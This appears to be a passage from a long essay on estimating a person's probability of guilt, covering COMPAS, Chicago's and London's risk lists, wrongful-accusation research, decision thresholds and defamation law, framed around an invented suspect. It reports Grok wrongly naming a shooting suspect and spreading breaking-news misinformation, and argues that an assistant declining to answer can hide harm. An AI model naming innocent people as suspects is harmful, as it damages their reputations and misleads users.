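Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published a simple proof in 2017. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of "high" labels that prove right, and *m* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. Then the share of people with no new arrest who get a "high" label must be

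p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have different base rates but the same *v*, they cannot also have the same value for both this share and *m*, unless the tool's "high" labels are never wrong or nobody who reoffends gets one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with many levels.

The proof doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates measure new arrests rather than new crimes, so they might differ only because of policing. If half the people in each invented group commit a crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in Group A and 60% in Group B, the rates of new arrests will be 40% and 30%, as in the table. The labels would then be well calibrated for arrests but badly calibrated for crimes.

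ProPublica also made a mistake with the follow-up period. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that when people's two years had not ended, ProPublica dropped those without a new arrest but kept those with one, whom it should also have dropped. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%, so ProPublica's data journalists, working from court records, had overstated it by nearly a quarter. The percentages in ProPublica's table of mistakes hardly change, since each concerns only people with a new arrest or only people without one, but the share of higher-risk predictions that proved right does fall.

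We can also use the original figures to calculate how strong a COMPAS label was as evidence. Among Black defendants, 72% of those with a new arrest and 44.9% of those without one had the higher-risk label, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The ratio for white defendants was 2.2. Either ratio would raise Vell's 1% prior to about 2%.

The same trade-off applies to groups defined by acquaintance. In the records that name Leon Tarn, people who traveled with the offender had a base rate of 10%. If traveling and going to the parties are independent, 18 innocent travelers went to the parties, and a well-calibrated assistant would give each of them a 47% probability of guilt. It would give a probability below 1% to innocent tradespeople who went to the parties but never traveled. If a user treated anything above 40% as suspicious, everyone wrongly suspected would be a traveler, even though the assistant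 had made no error.

### The margin of error for one person

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that actuarial tools could provide almost no information about an individual. They calculated margins of error for two widely used tools for predicting violence, first for groups and then for one member of a group.

The invented tool had a 40% rate among 100 people. By a standard formula, we can be 95% confident that the true rate for such people is between 31% and 50%. To get a margin for an individual, Hart and his colleagues put a sample size of one into the same formula. For the invented tool, this gives a range of 4% to 92%, which seems to make the 40% useless.

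Statisticians objected that the second calculation has no meaning. The formula uses the rate in a sample to give a range for the rate in the population it came from. Setting the sample size to one treats 40% as the reoffending rate observed in a single person, which could only be 0% or 100%. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard pointed out in 2010 that a range meant to contain one person's result will nearly always stretch from "no" to "yes", because those are the only possible results. This would be true even of a perfect tool, so the range's width doesn't measure accuracy. Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected the individual margins on similar grounds in 2015.

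The critics were right about the formula, but Hart and his colleagues had reason to worry that a group's rate may not fit its members. The 100 people might consist of 50 with a 20% chance of a new arrest and 50 with a 60% chance. The group's rate would still be 40%, which fits nobody in it, and a larger sample would not reveal the problem. This is the reference class problem again, and the remedy is to find the fact that separates the two halves.

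An assistant that gives "5% to 15%" for Vell has no sample, so its range can't be a margin of error in the usual sense. The range could show how the estimate changes with different priors, but a reader will know that only if the assistant explains it.

### What two supreme courts required

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, and that using it meant judging him by what other people had done.

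In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor when a judge considers whether the person can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes a score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet checked the scoring tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised questions about how it treats minorities, and that the score can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The court noted that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records used to calculate his scores.

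The required warning contains no error rates, so a judge learns to be careful but not how careful. The judge also still sees the score. An assistant's usual disclaimer that its estimate is "not a verdict" has the same weaknesses.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in one respect in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, complained that the prison service had assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The court held that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known of the concern for years and had not done the research. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong, and the court did not find that they were. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant estimates guilt from acquaintance should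 find out whether those estimates are any good, because the people named in them can't.

### Chicago's list of people linked to homicide victims

Chicago's police used people's social connections more directly than COMPAS did. Sociologists had found that people connected to homicide victims were more likely to become victims themselves. The Illinois Institute of Technology turned this finding into a formula for the police, who called the result the Strategic Subject List.

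The first version used only two facts about a person with an arrest record. One was how many of the people arrested with him later became homicide victims. The other was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone he had been arrested with. The formula covered five years and gave recent links more weight, and the score rose ever more steeply as links added up. It estimated some people's risk at thousands of times the general public's. The developers did not trust multiples that large, so they capped the scores at "500+".

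In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the result for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*. The police had refused to choose people for the list at random, which would have allowed the best test. But headquarters had left off some people with high scores and included others with lower ones. The researchers could therefore compare the 426 with arrestees who were not on the list but also had links to homicide victims. They gave more weight to arrestees whose age, arrests and scores resembled those of people on the list.

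Over the next year, 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. Saunders and her colleagues reported how common this was in each group:

| Group | Became homicide victims within a year |
|---|---|
| People on the list | 0.7% |
| Other arrestees with a link to a homicide victim | about 0.4% |
| Arrestees with no such link | 0.029% |
| Residents with no arrest record | 0.003% |

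The links did help predict who would be killed. Of the 320 victims who had arrest records, 67, or 21%, had a link to an earlier victim, compared with about 2% of other arrestees. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, the same as the invented ratio for Vell's dinner, but this one was measured on more than 870,000 people. Yet a link raised the chance of becoming a victim only from about 0.04% to about 0.4%, because homicide is rare. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as residents without a record, but more than 99% of them survived the year.

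The researchers found no sign that the list protected anyone. People on it were about as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide as similar people who were not. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list appeared, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested false starting dates in the previous six months. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most told their officers to make contact with the people on it. The researchers watched commanders give 48 presentations at the department's regular accountability meetings, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list.

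People on the police list, which scored their risk of being killed, were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. They were therefore using a person's risk of being killed as a reason to suspect that person of shooting someone else. The formula did not distinguish people who threatened others from people who were in danger because of whom they spent time with.

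Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this may have improved justice by catching more culprits. There is too little evidence to tell, because only nine people on the list had such an arrest, and the date of the shooting was missing for four of them. Extra contact with police explained almost none of the difference. If police consult a list when looking for suspects, the list will seem more accurate than it is. Suppose ten people on the list and ten similar people off it each shoot somebody. If police solve four of the shootings by listed people but only two of the others, listed people will appear twice as likely to be shooters. Checking an assistant's estimates against arrests would have the same problem if detectives had read those estimates.

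The fifth version no longer counted a person's arrests alongside others involved in violence. It relied mostly on the person's own record, such as age at the latest arrest, injuries in earlier shootings and arrests for violence, but still included gang affiliation, which the sixth version dropped. According to the developers, 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved formula were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure covers both victims and offenders in shootings, a much broader outcome than the 0.7% figure covers, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the formula improved.

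The scores came into use faster than anyone checked them. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because everyone arrested in the previous four years got one. A person arrested for a minor traffic offense could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the scores counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. Officers put scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and some people whom the police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again.

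Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but a district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were in a gang. RAND's study of the first version came out when the police were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five, and the program ended on November 1, 2019.

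### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix, a list of people linked to gangs, after the 2011 riots. The force says officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that a person belonged to a gang before adding them. Officers then scored the person on evidence of violence, weapons, and involvement in gang violence or danger from it, and graded the result red, amber or green.

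Many people on the list had no recorded sign of violence. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) describes an analysis of more than 7,000 people who had been on it, for an average of more than two years. At any given time, 38% had a harm score of zero. Three-quarters were under 25, and 80% were Black, which was disproportionate to young Black men's likelihood of committing gang violence or being victims of it.

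The review also found that offending fell after people joined the list and stayed lower after they left it. The police inferred that the Matrix was "key in reducing risk". That doesn't follow, because officers tend to add people after a year in which they offended unusually often. If a man averages one offense a year and officers add him after a year with three, we should expect about one the next year whether or not he is on a list. People also commit fewer crimes as they leave their teens. Chicago's evaluators used a comparison group to account for these effects, but the London figures that the police cited covered only people on the Matrix.

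The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the list in 2018. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* says the regulator accepted that fighting gang violence was a valid purpose but found that police had used the list unlawfully. They had not properly distinguished victims from offenders and had shared the data too widely. Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix* adds that people with a risk score of zero remained on informal lists on officers' own hard drives, so removing a name from the official database would not have removed it from those lists.

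In 2022 the musician Awate Suleiman and the group UNJUST UK, helped by the human rights organization Liberty, took the Metropolitan Police to court over the Gangs Matrix. Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) says the police conceded that the Matrix was unlawful. Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that, shortly before the hearing, they agreed to redesign it. They also removed everyone in the green band, about 65% of the list. The Mayor of London's *Hundreds of young Londoners removed from Met's Gang Violence Matrix* (2022) describes people in that band as low-risk and listed because of a previous link with a gang.

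The police stopped using the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with a Violence Harm Assessment. Ffrench and Whitfield, critics of the Matrix, write that the new tool scores particular offenses, keeps people on it for a limited time and doesn't share their data with other agencies. They still consider it discriminatory, because 67% of the people on it are Black and the police have not explained why.

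Both cities therefore moved from whom people knew toward what the police had recorded them doing. Their reasons differed, and neither change proves that association has no predictive value, since it had some in Chicago's first version. But in both cities, many people had little on record besides their associations, and they were mostly harmless and hard to tell from victims. Other police forces have kept broad criteria. Dazed's *Predictive policing is super charging racism* quotes the criteria of a Manchester system, which can count someone as active in a gang context if he "socialises and is seen to socialise" with gang members.

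### Risk prediction in 2025 and 2026

Governments still score individuals, although the European Union now bans AI systems that predict a person's crimes from profiling alone. Statewatch (2025), a civil liberties group, reported that a system for predicting reoffending in England and Wales was profiling more than 1,300 people a day. The system is over 20 years old and now uses AI techniques. The law journal eucrim noted plans to replace it in 2026. By October 2026 the British government was also using AI in its early-release program for prisoners, according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026).

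The most disputed project is the UK Ministry of Justice's work on homicide risk. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* drew on documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. The ministry originally called the work the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025) quotes the project's stated purpose, to review "offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide".

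The ministry and its critics disagree about whose data it used. GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers* reports that officials insist everyone in the data had at least one conviction. According to *UK government developing controversial AI murder prediction tool*, Statewatch says police in Greater Manchester shared data on up to half a million people, including victims and suspects. The ministry described the project as research only and promised a report.

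Chicago's problem with rare events would be severe here. Suppose one in 10,000 people with a conviction will kill somebody in the next two years, and a very good tool flags 90% of them and only 1% of everybody else. Among a million people with a conviction, it would flag 90 future killers and 9,999 others, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would go on to kill. Researchers could still use such data to learn which circumstances matter, without scoring anyone.

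### Safeguards that a chat answer lacks

Critics could expose the faults of these systems because the scores came with definitions, dates and records. An assistant's answer about a suspect comes with much less of this information.

| Safeguard | Scoring tools | Chat answer about guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | New arrests for COMPAS; homicide victims for Chicago's first version; London mixed offenders with victims | Only if the user or assistant names a precise act |
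| Follow-up data | Two years of arrests in Florida; one year of shootings and homicides in Chicago | Usually none, since most suspicions are never resolved |
| Published errors | By race for COMPAS; for one version of Chicago's list | None for estimates about named suspects |
| Route to challenge | Loomis and Ewert went to court; campaigners in London went to court too | Hard to use, because the person rarely knows that anyone asked |

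These safeguards worked slowly and often failed. Chicago's police scored hundreds of thousands of people with versions of a risk score that nobody had evaluated, and London's list lasted more than five years after the regulator found its use unlawful. Still, reporters were able to obtain thousands of COMPAS scores and match them with court records, which nobody outside an AI company can do with the estimates in its private chats.

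An assistant can provide the first safeguard itself by stating exactly which act its estimate concerns. Its developer could provide follow-up data and error rates for some offenses, for instance through the random audits of hospital suppliers described earlier. But neither the assistant nor its developer could give Vell the chance Loomis had to check what went into his score, because she doesn't know that her neighbor asked.

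## What false suspicion costs, and which decisions a probability can support

Nora Vell may not learn that her neighbor asked a chatbot about her until people start treating her differently. Researchers have interviewed people who faced an employer or the police over formal accusations that later collapsed. Their experiences are only a rough guide to what Vell might suffer, because the suspicion of her would come from a chatbot's percentage.

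### People who were wrongly accused

*The Impact of Being Wrongly Accused of Abuse in Occupations of Trust* (Hoyle, Speechley and Burnett, 2016) analyzes accounts from 30 people in Britain. Most worked in education, and most of the allegations concerned sexual abuse of children. The study included only people whom the law regards as innocent. Prosecutors never charged 14 of them, courts acquitted 15, and one won an appeal against conviction.

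Most of those who had a job at the time lost it or could no longer work with children or vulnerable adults. Some had to stop discussing the allegations with colleagues, so they lost support and found it harder to prepare a defense. People who later made new friends had to either tell them about the accusation or worry that they would find out.

*Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences* (Brooks and Greenberg, 2020) reviewed 20 papers and reported how many of 30 people described each kind of harm.

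| Harm | People, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Damaged reputation or stigma | 29 |
| Significant financial burden | 28 |
| Withdrawal from other people | 26 |
| Depression | 23, of whom 8 had suicidal thoughts |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 18 |
| Strain on an intimate relationship | 17 |

The review also covers a 1989 American study of 100 people falsely charged with child sexual abuse. Of these, 82 lost a job or suffered some other penalty at work, and 28 sold the family home to pay legal costs. Eight said that fighting the charge had brought their family closer.

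We can't use these numbers to estimate how often a false accusation causes depression. Nearly all the studies in the review were small, none had a control group, and the participants had volunteered. Hoyle and colleagues found many of their participants through an organization that supports people accused of abuse at work, and someone who recovered quickly has less reason to join one. The researchers also accept that some participants may be guilty. Child abuse carries a worse stigma than false invoices do, so Vell would probably suffer less than these participants did. But nearly half of them had never faced a charge, which suggests that suspicion can do serious damage even when a case never reaches court.

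### Questions, denials and corrections

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed people newspaper headlines about strangers. Some headlines made an accusation, such as "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia", while others phrased the accusation as a question or denied it. According to *There was not, they did not*, a later paper on how people remember denials, readers thought worse of the person after a question or a denial than after a neutral headline. The later paper adds that questions and denials may do as much harm as a direct accusation, although in Wegner's own account the denials did less.

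Readers may take a question as a sign that the person asking it knows something. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested this using recorded interviews and 155 male students. Some students heard only the interviewer's questions. If the interviewer had asked what the woman being interviewed did to liven up a party, they rated her as more extroverted than students who heard no interview did. If the questions were about feeling left out, they rated her as more introverted, even though in both cases they recognized that the questions were biased. In a second experiment, students who learned that the questions had been drawn at random from a fishbowl stopped treating them as evidence.

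When somebody publicly asks an assistant whether Vell helped Orrin, other readers may infer that she did, even before the assistant answers. The fishbowl result suggests that an assistant could limit the damage by saying where the suspicion came from. If it came only from a phone number in an address book, the assistant should say so. Adding that nobody has charged her may not be enough.

In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested two ways of undoing an insinuation. In 2012 they had 1,000 Americans read short news items about an invented Alaska state senator who suddenly resigned. One group read only about the resignation. A second also read hints that it was connected to a bribery investigation. A third read the hints and then the senator's denial, supported by a letter from prosecutors saying he was not under investigation. The last group read all of this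 and then learned that he had actually resigned to become president of a university. The table compares the other three groups with the first.

| What people read | Belief that he broke the law (5-point scale) | Opinion of him (6-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints of bribery | 0.78 higher | 0.58 lower |
| Hints, denial and letter | 0.55 higher | 0.39 lower |
| Hints, denial, letter and real reason | 0.06 higher | 0.08 higher |

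The denial and the letter removed less than a third of the extra suspicion, while adding another explanation removed nearly all of it. Some of the suspicion that remained after the letter may have been reasonable, because a man can take bribes without being under investigation. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can correct a rumor better by explaining the dinner ("it was the sailing club's annual dinner") than by saying "there is no proof that Vell was involved." The assistant needs evidence for that explanation, though, and often won't have it.

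Corrections sometimes work completely. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave people 27 statements about a man called John, including a discreditable one that a later statement retracted. In one experiment, the discreditable statement was that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. The retracted claim continued to harm John's reputation in only one of the three experiments. The paper also describes earlier research in which people read that a politician had taken donations from a convicted felon, and then that he had not. The claim continued to hurt him only among supporters of the other party.

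All of John's readers saw the retraction within a few minutes of the accusation, but Vell's neighbors might read the accusation in March and never see the correction.

### Whether a percentage carries extra weight

A number can influence people even when they know it is meaningless. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German lawyers roll a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded, before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Lawyers who rolled a nine chose an average of about eight months, and those who rolled a three chose about five. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. If dice can have this effect, "Vell: 30%" may well influence a reader who doesn't really trust chatbots, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

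*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. When the researchers disclosed that Grok had written the fact-check, its effect depended on the reader's political party. The fact-checks judged whether a claim was true, so the experiment can't show whether "80% likely" persuades people more than "probably" does.

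People in authority have also trusted computers too much. Britain's Post Office accused many of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches of causing shortfalls that were really errors in its accounting software, Horizon. Foster (2024), in *Case Study of Traumatised Sub-Postmasters*, describes assessing 14 of them for compensation claims. Courts had convicted ten, and four of those went to prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. At the time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could hardly inspect the software for such evidence, and Vell would be no better able to inspect an assistant.

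### Sunil Tripathi and the Charlie Kirk shooting

Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student, disappeared in March 2013. A month later, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and the FBI published photographs of two suspects. Users of the discussion site Reddit thought one of them looked like Tripathi. That night, people on Twitter claimed that the Boston police had named him over their radio, and some journalists repeated the claim. His family received so much abuse that they took down the Facebook page they were using to look for him. By morning it was clear that the bombers were two brothers with no connection to him. A few days later, Tripathi's body was found in the water in Providence, Rhode Island. He had apparently died before the bombing. Reddit's general manager apologized to the family for what he called "online witch hunts".

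Resemblance to a blurred photograph is weak evidence. If one young man in 2,000 looks that much like the suspect, a large region with 400,000 young men has about 200 who do. Tripathi's disappearance made him more noticeable than the other 199, but young men go missing for many reasons. People repeating his name also made it seem that several sources had identified him independently, when most of them were copying one another.

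The chatbot Grok made a similar mistake in September 2025, after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok identified the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities named the real suspect. Grok later retracted the identification, but users were already sharing the innocent person's name and face. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Grok has also confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia and US strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises people not to trust it on breaking news, though he thinks its assessments may be right more often than not overall.

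Reddit users argued in public, and some objected to naming Tripathi. But someone who asks an assistant in a private chat hears no objections unless the assistant raises them.

### One error, many readers

Renault and his colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, on X between February and September 2025. Other accounts of their research give lower totals. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites 1,555,275, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported almost 1.4 million. By any of these counts, the bots received thousands of requests a day.

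Demand has not fallen since. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a random 10% of those containing one of a few set phrases, such as "is this true". That implies about 8,000 requests a day with those phrases alone. Most requests concern politics, economics or current events, and nobody has counted how many ask about a person's guilt.

Grok is nearly as accurate as professional fact-checkers on ordinary claims. Wack and Warren report that, on 188 posts, it agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. But a chatbot can repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about Vell, and it has mistaken another woman's fraud conviction for hers. All 1,000 may be told that she was convicted. If they had asked 1,000 of her acquaintances instead, a few might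 have made that mistake, and the others would have contradicted them.

Comparing two assistants will catch some errors. On 13.6% of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one of them was wrong. Comparing them doesn't help when both have read the same false report.

Readers also get little to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers included a named source or a link. Another 59.8% contained vague references to reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. X's Community Notes program lets users correct posts, but only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note. The program also displays only notes written to flag a post as misleading. If Vell posted a letter from prosecutors clearing her and people doubted it, no note could publicly confirm that the letter was real. In earlier research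 that Wack and Warren cite, many of Grok's replies reached only a small audience, so most of its mistakes probably don't spread far.

### When nobody passes on a warning

Unjustified silence also harms people. Hoyle and colleagues begin their report by acknowledging that British authorities often failed to investigate reports of abuse and that many victims were not believed. They recognize that some people may fear research on wrongful accusations will discourage victims from coming forward, but they argue that listening to the wrongly accused does not diminish what victims can teach.

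The American financier Bernard Madoff ran a fraud that cost investors billions of dollars before it collapsed in December 2008. In 2005, the analyst Harry Markopolos had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, a long memo listing reasons for suspicion. He called it "highly likely" that Madoff was running the world's largest Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that SEC staff had never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party, which would have been an easy way to find out whether the trades were real.

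Markopolos relied mainly on Madoff's own claims, such as that he earned steady profits from a strategy that could not have produced them. Such claims are much stronger evidence than whom a person had dinner with. Markopolos also took his warning to people who could investigate it privately, so even a mistaken warning would have done Madoff little harm.

The harm done when an assistant declines to answer is easy to underestimate because the victims may never learn that somebody had a suspicion. An investor who loses money may not know that an assistant declined to answer a question about the man who took it. The harm from a false accusation is easier to see, since an innocent person who loses a job over one knows what it did.

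### The threshold for acting

Decision theory offers a way to weigh the two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the person is guilty, C_false the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

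Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful accusation is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for accusing someone is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. If needlessly taking a quiet precaution is a twentieth as bad as the harm it might prevent, the threshold for taking it is 1/21, or about 5%.

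Vell's 9% falls between them. Her employer would have reason to get a second person to check her invoices, but not to dismiss her. A prior of 10% instead of 1% would raise her probability of guilt to 53%, but neither decision would change. People who can't agree on a reference class may therefore still agree on what to do. With a prior of 0.1%, though, the probability would be about 1%, and even the second check would not be worthwhile.

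The formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If the second check would catch only half of all false invoices, its threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The estimate for Vell is almost exactly that, so the decision would depend on differences too small to measure.

High thresholds also require much better calibration than low ones. Suppose an assistant assigns each of 100 people a 95% probability of guilt, but only 50 are guilty. If each missed culprit counts as one unit of harm and each wrongful accusation as ten, accusing all 100 causes 500 units of harm, while accusing nobody causes 50. The same error would not change the decision to take the quiet precaution, because the true figure of 50% is still far above the 5% threshold.

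The formula accounts for the seriousness of the accusation in the harms it weighs, so the probability estimate doesn't need to be adjusted for it. But the formula isn't a complete theory of justice. It would allow a court to convict all 100 people who carried televisions out of the shop, because each is 99% likely to be a thief. Philosophers such as Martin Smith reject those verdicts for reasons other than the error rate.

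### A babysitter, an investigation and a post

The cost ratios below are invented to show how much the threshold depends on what the user plans to do. Reasonable people would choose other ratios.

| Decision | Cost to an innocent person, compared with the harm it might prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a different babysitter for one evening | 1 to 200 | about 0.5% |
| Spend a week investigating privately | 1 to 50 | about 2% |
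| Accuse somebody in a public post | 50 to 1 | about 98% |

A parent can turn down a babysitter on a very slight suspicion, because the sitter loses only one evening's pay, while the child might be seriously harmed. But the replacement would be a stranger too. If the first sitter has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the replacement has a 0.7% chance, switching lowers the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to justify rejecting the first. The parent would probably learn more by calling a reference than from either percentage.

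The calculation changes if every parent in town gets the same answer. If 100 families turn the sitter down, she may lose her livelihood. Counted in units of one lost evening, that harm may be 2,000 rather than the 100 units for 100 separate evenings. The harm the families might avoid is 100 × 200, or 20,000 units, so the threshold for the whole group is 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. Each parent still sees only one canceled evening and so has no reason to use the higher threshold.

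Journalists can also start from a low probability, since they mostly need to decide where to look first. Vell's 9% would justify a week of reading court records and invoices. A journalist who investigated 50 people at 2% each would expect to find one guilty person, and the other 49 would lose little as long as the work stayed private. Calling each person's employer to ask about fraud would end that privacy, and the employer might take the question as evidence, as the students did in Swann's experiment. Publishing the story has a much higher threshold, and by then the journalist should have documents to rely on instead of an assistant's estimate.

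A public post rarely prevents much harm, because its readers usually have no invoices to check. An innocent person can still lose a job over it, and a correction may never reach the same readers. Posting "9%" is more accurate than posting "guilty", but the headline experiments suggest it may leave Vell worse off than if nobody had raised the subject.

### Who pays, and where the number goes

In all three decisions, a mistake usually harms someone other than the person who asks. The neighbor who asks about Vell loses nothing if she is innocent. If he counts only the harm to himself, he will set C_false close to zero and conclude that almost any suspicion justifies acting. Missing a culprit may also harm someone else, such as the babysitter's next family or the patients of a hospital that pays false invoices. An assistant that explains the threshold should therefore ask the user to count what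 Vell would lose.

An assistant can't ensure that users apply a probability of guilt only to the decision it was meant for. Suppose a quiet check does Vell one unit of harm if she is innocent and prevents 20 units of harm if she is guilty, while a public accusation does her 200 units of harm if she is innocent and prevents the same 20 if she is guilty. At a 9% probability of guilt, each quiet check does 0.89 units of good on average (0.09 × 20 − 0.91 × 1), and each accusation does about 180 units of harm. If more than about one user in 200 posts the figure as an accusation and the rest make the quiet check, giving out the figure does more harm than good.

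That calculation overstates the benefit of giving a figure, because it assumes that every check prevents a separate fraud. It also omits a possible benefit, since some of those users would have posted the rumor anyway, and a low number might have stopped them. An assistant can't measure either effect from one conversation.

But an assistant can ask what the user is trying to decide, and the best advice often doesn't depend on the probability. An employer worried about Vell can require two signatures on every invoice. This protects the business from any dishonest bookkeeper, including one who isn't in Orrin's address book, and the employer doesn't have to tell anyone that they suspected Vell.

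## What the law and company rules allow

Courts dealt with accusations that stop short of certainty long before chatbots existed, because newspapers often report that somebody is "suspected" of a crime or "under investigation". Defamation law therefore offers some guidance on a statement such as "Nora Vell is 70% likely to have helped with the fraud", but less on who should be liable when a machine makes it.

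### Whether "70%" is a fact or an opinion

Defamation means telling other people something false that damages a person's reputation. If Vell sued an AI company over the 70%, the company would probably argue that the figure was only an opinion.

That argument often fails in the United States. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a newspaper column implying a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court refused to exempt opinions from defamation law, reasoning that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Listeners will assume the speaker knows facts that support the opinion. Even a speaker who sets out those facts may imply something false, if the facts are incomplete or the speaker has misjudged them.

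The court still protected obvious exaggeration, and it required that a statement on a matter of public concern be provable as false before the speaker can be liable, at least if the defendant is a media organization. In an earlier case, a newspaper had reported that people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the court thought that even the most careless reader would not take this as an accusation of crime. Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, quotes an assessment that media lawyers replaced "opinion" with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs after the ruling, and that most courts reached the same results as before. But a company could hardly call "70%" hyperbole, because it sounds like a measurement.

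Proving the 70% false would be harder. Vell's innocence would not refute the figure, so her lawyer would have to challenge something it implies. A 70% given without reasoning implies that the assistant has seen strong evidence against her, which is false if it has seen only an address book and a dinner. If the assistant instead says 91% because it has counted the club dinner three times, every fact it lists is true, but the estimate looks like the kind of bad assessment the court had in mind. An estimate of 9% given with its reasoning would leave her lawyer much less to challenge.

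She would also have to prove fault. Public officials and public figures must show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person like Vell needs to show only some lesser fault, such as negligence. The court reasoned that private people have fewer ways to answer an accusation and have not chosen a public life.

### Guilt, suspicion and grounds to investigate

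English courts sort accusations into three levels, named after the case in which Elaine Chase, a children's nurse, sued the publisher of the *Sun*. In June 2000 the newspaper ran the headline "Nurse is probed over 18 deaths" and compared the investigation with the cases of two murderers, the nurse Beverley Allitt and the doctor Harold Shipman. Police later concluded there were no grounds to suspect Chase of hastening any child's death.

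| Level | What the words allege | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person is guilty | Guilt |
| 2 | There are reasonable grounds to suspect the person | Facts that justify suspicion, normally about the person's own conduct |
| 3 | There are grounds to investigate the person | The fact that an inquiry exists may be enough |

The right-hand column follows the Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay*. The *Sun*'s publisher tried to defend a level 2 meaning by relying on a mother's complaint, accusations by colleagues, and a police investigation involving 53 officers and 155 interviews (Brooke 2002, *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd*). The trial judge struck out this defense, and the appeal court agreed. A defendant normally has to point to something the claimant did, and can't rely on other people's allegations or on events after publication. The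 number of officers showed how seriously the police took the accusations, but not whether they were true.

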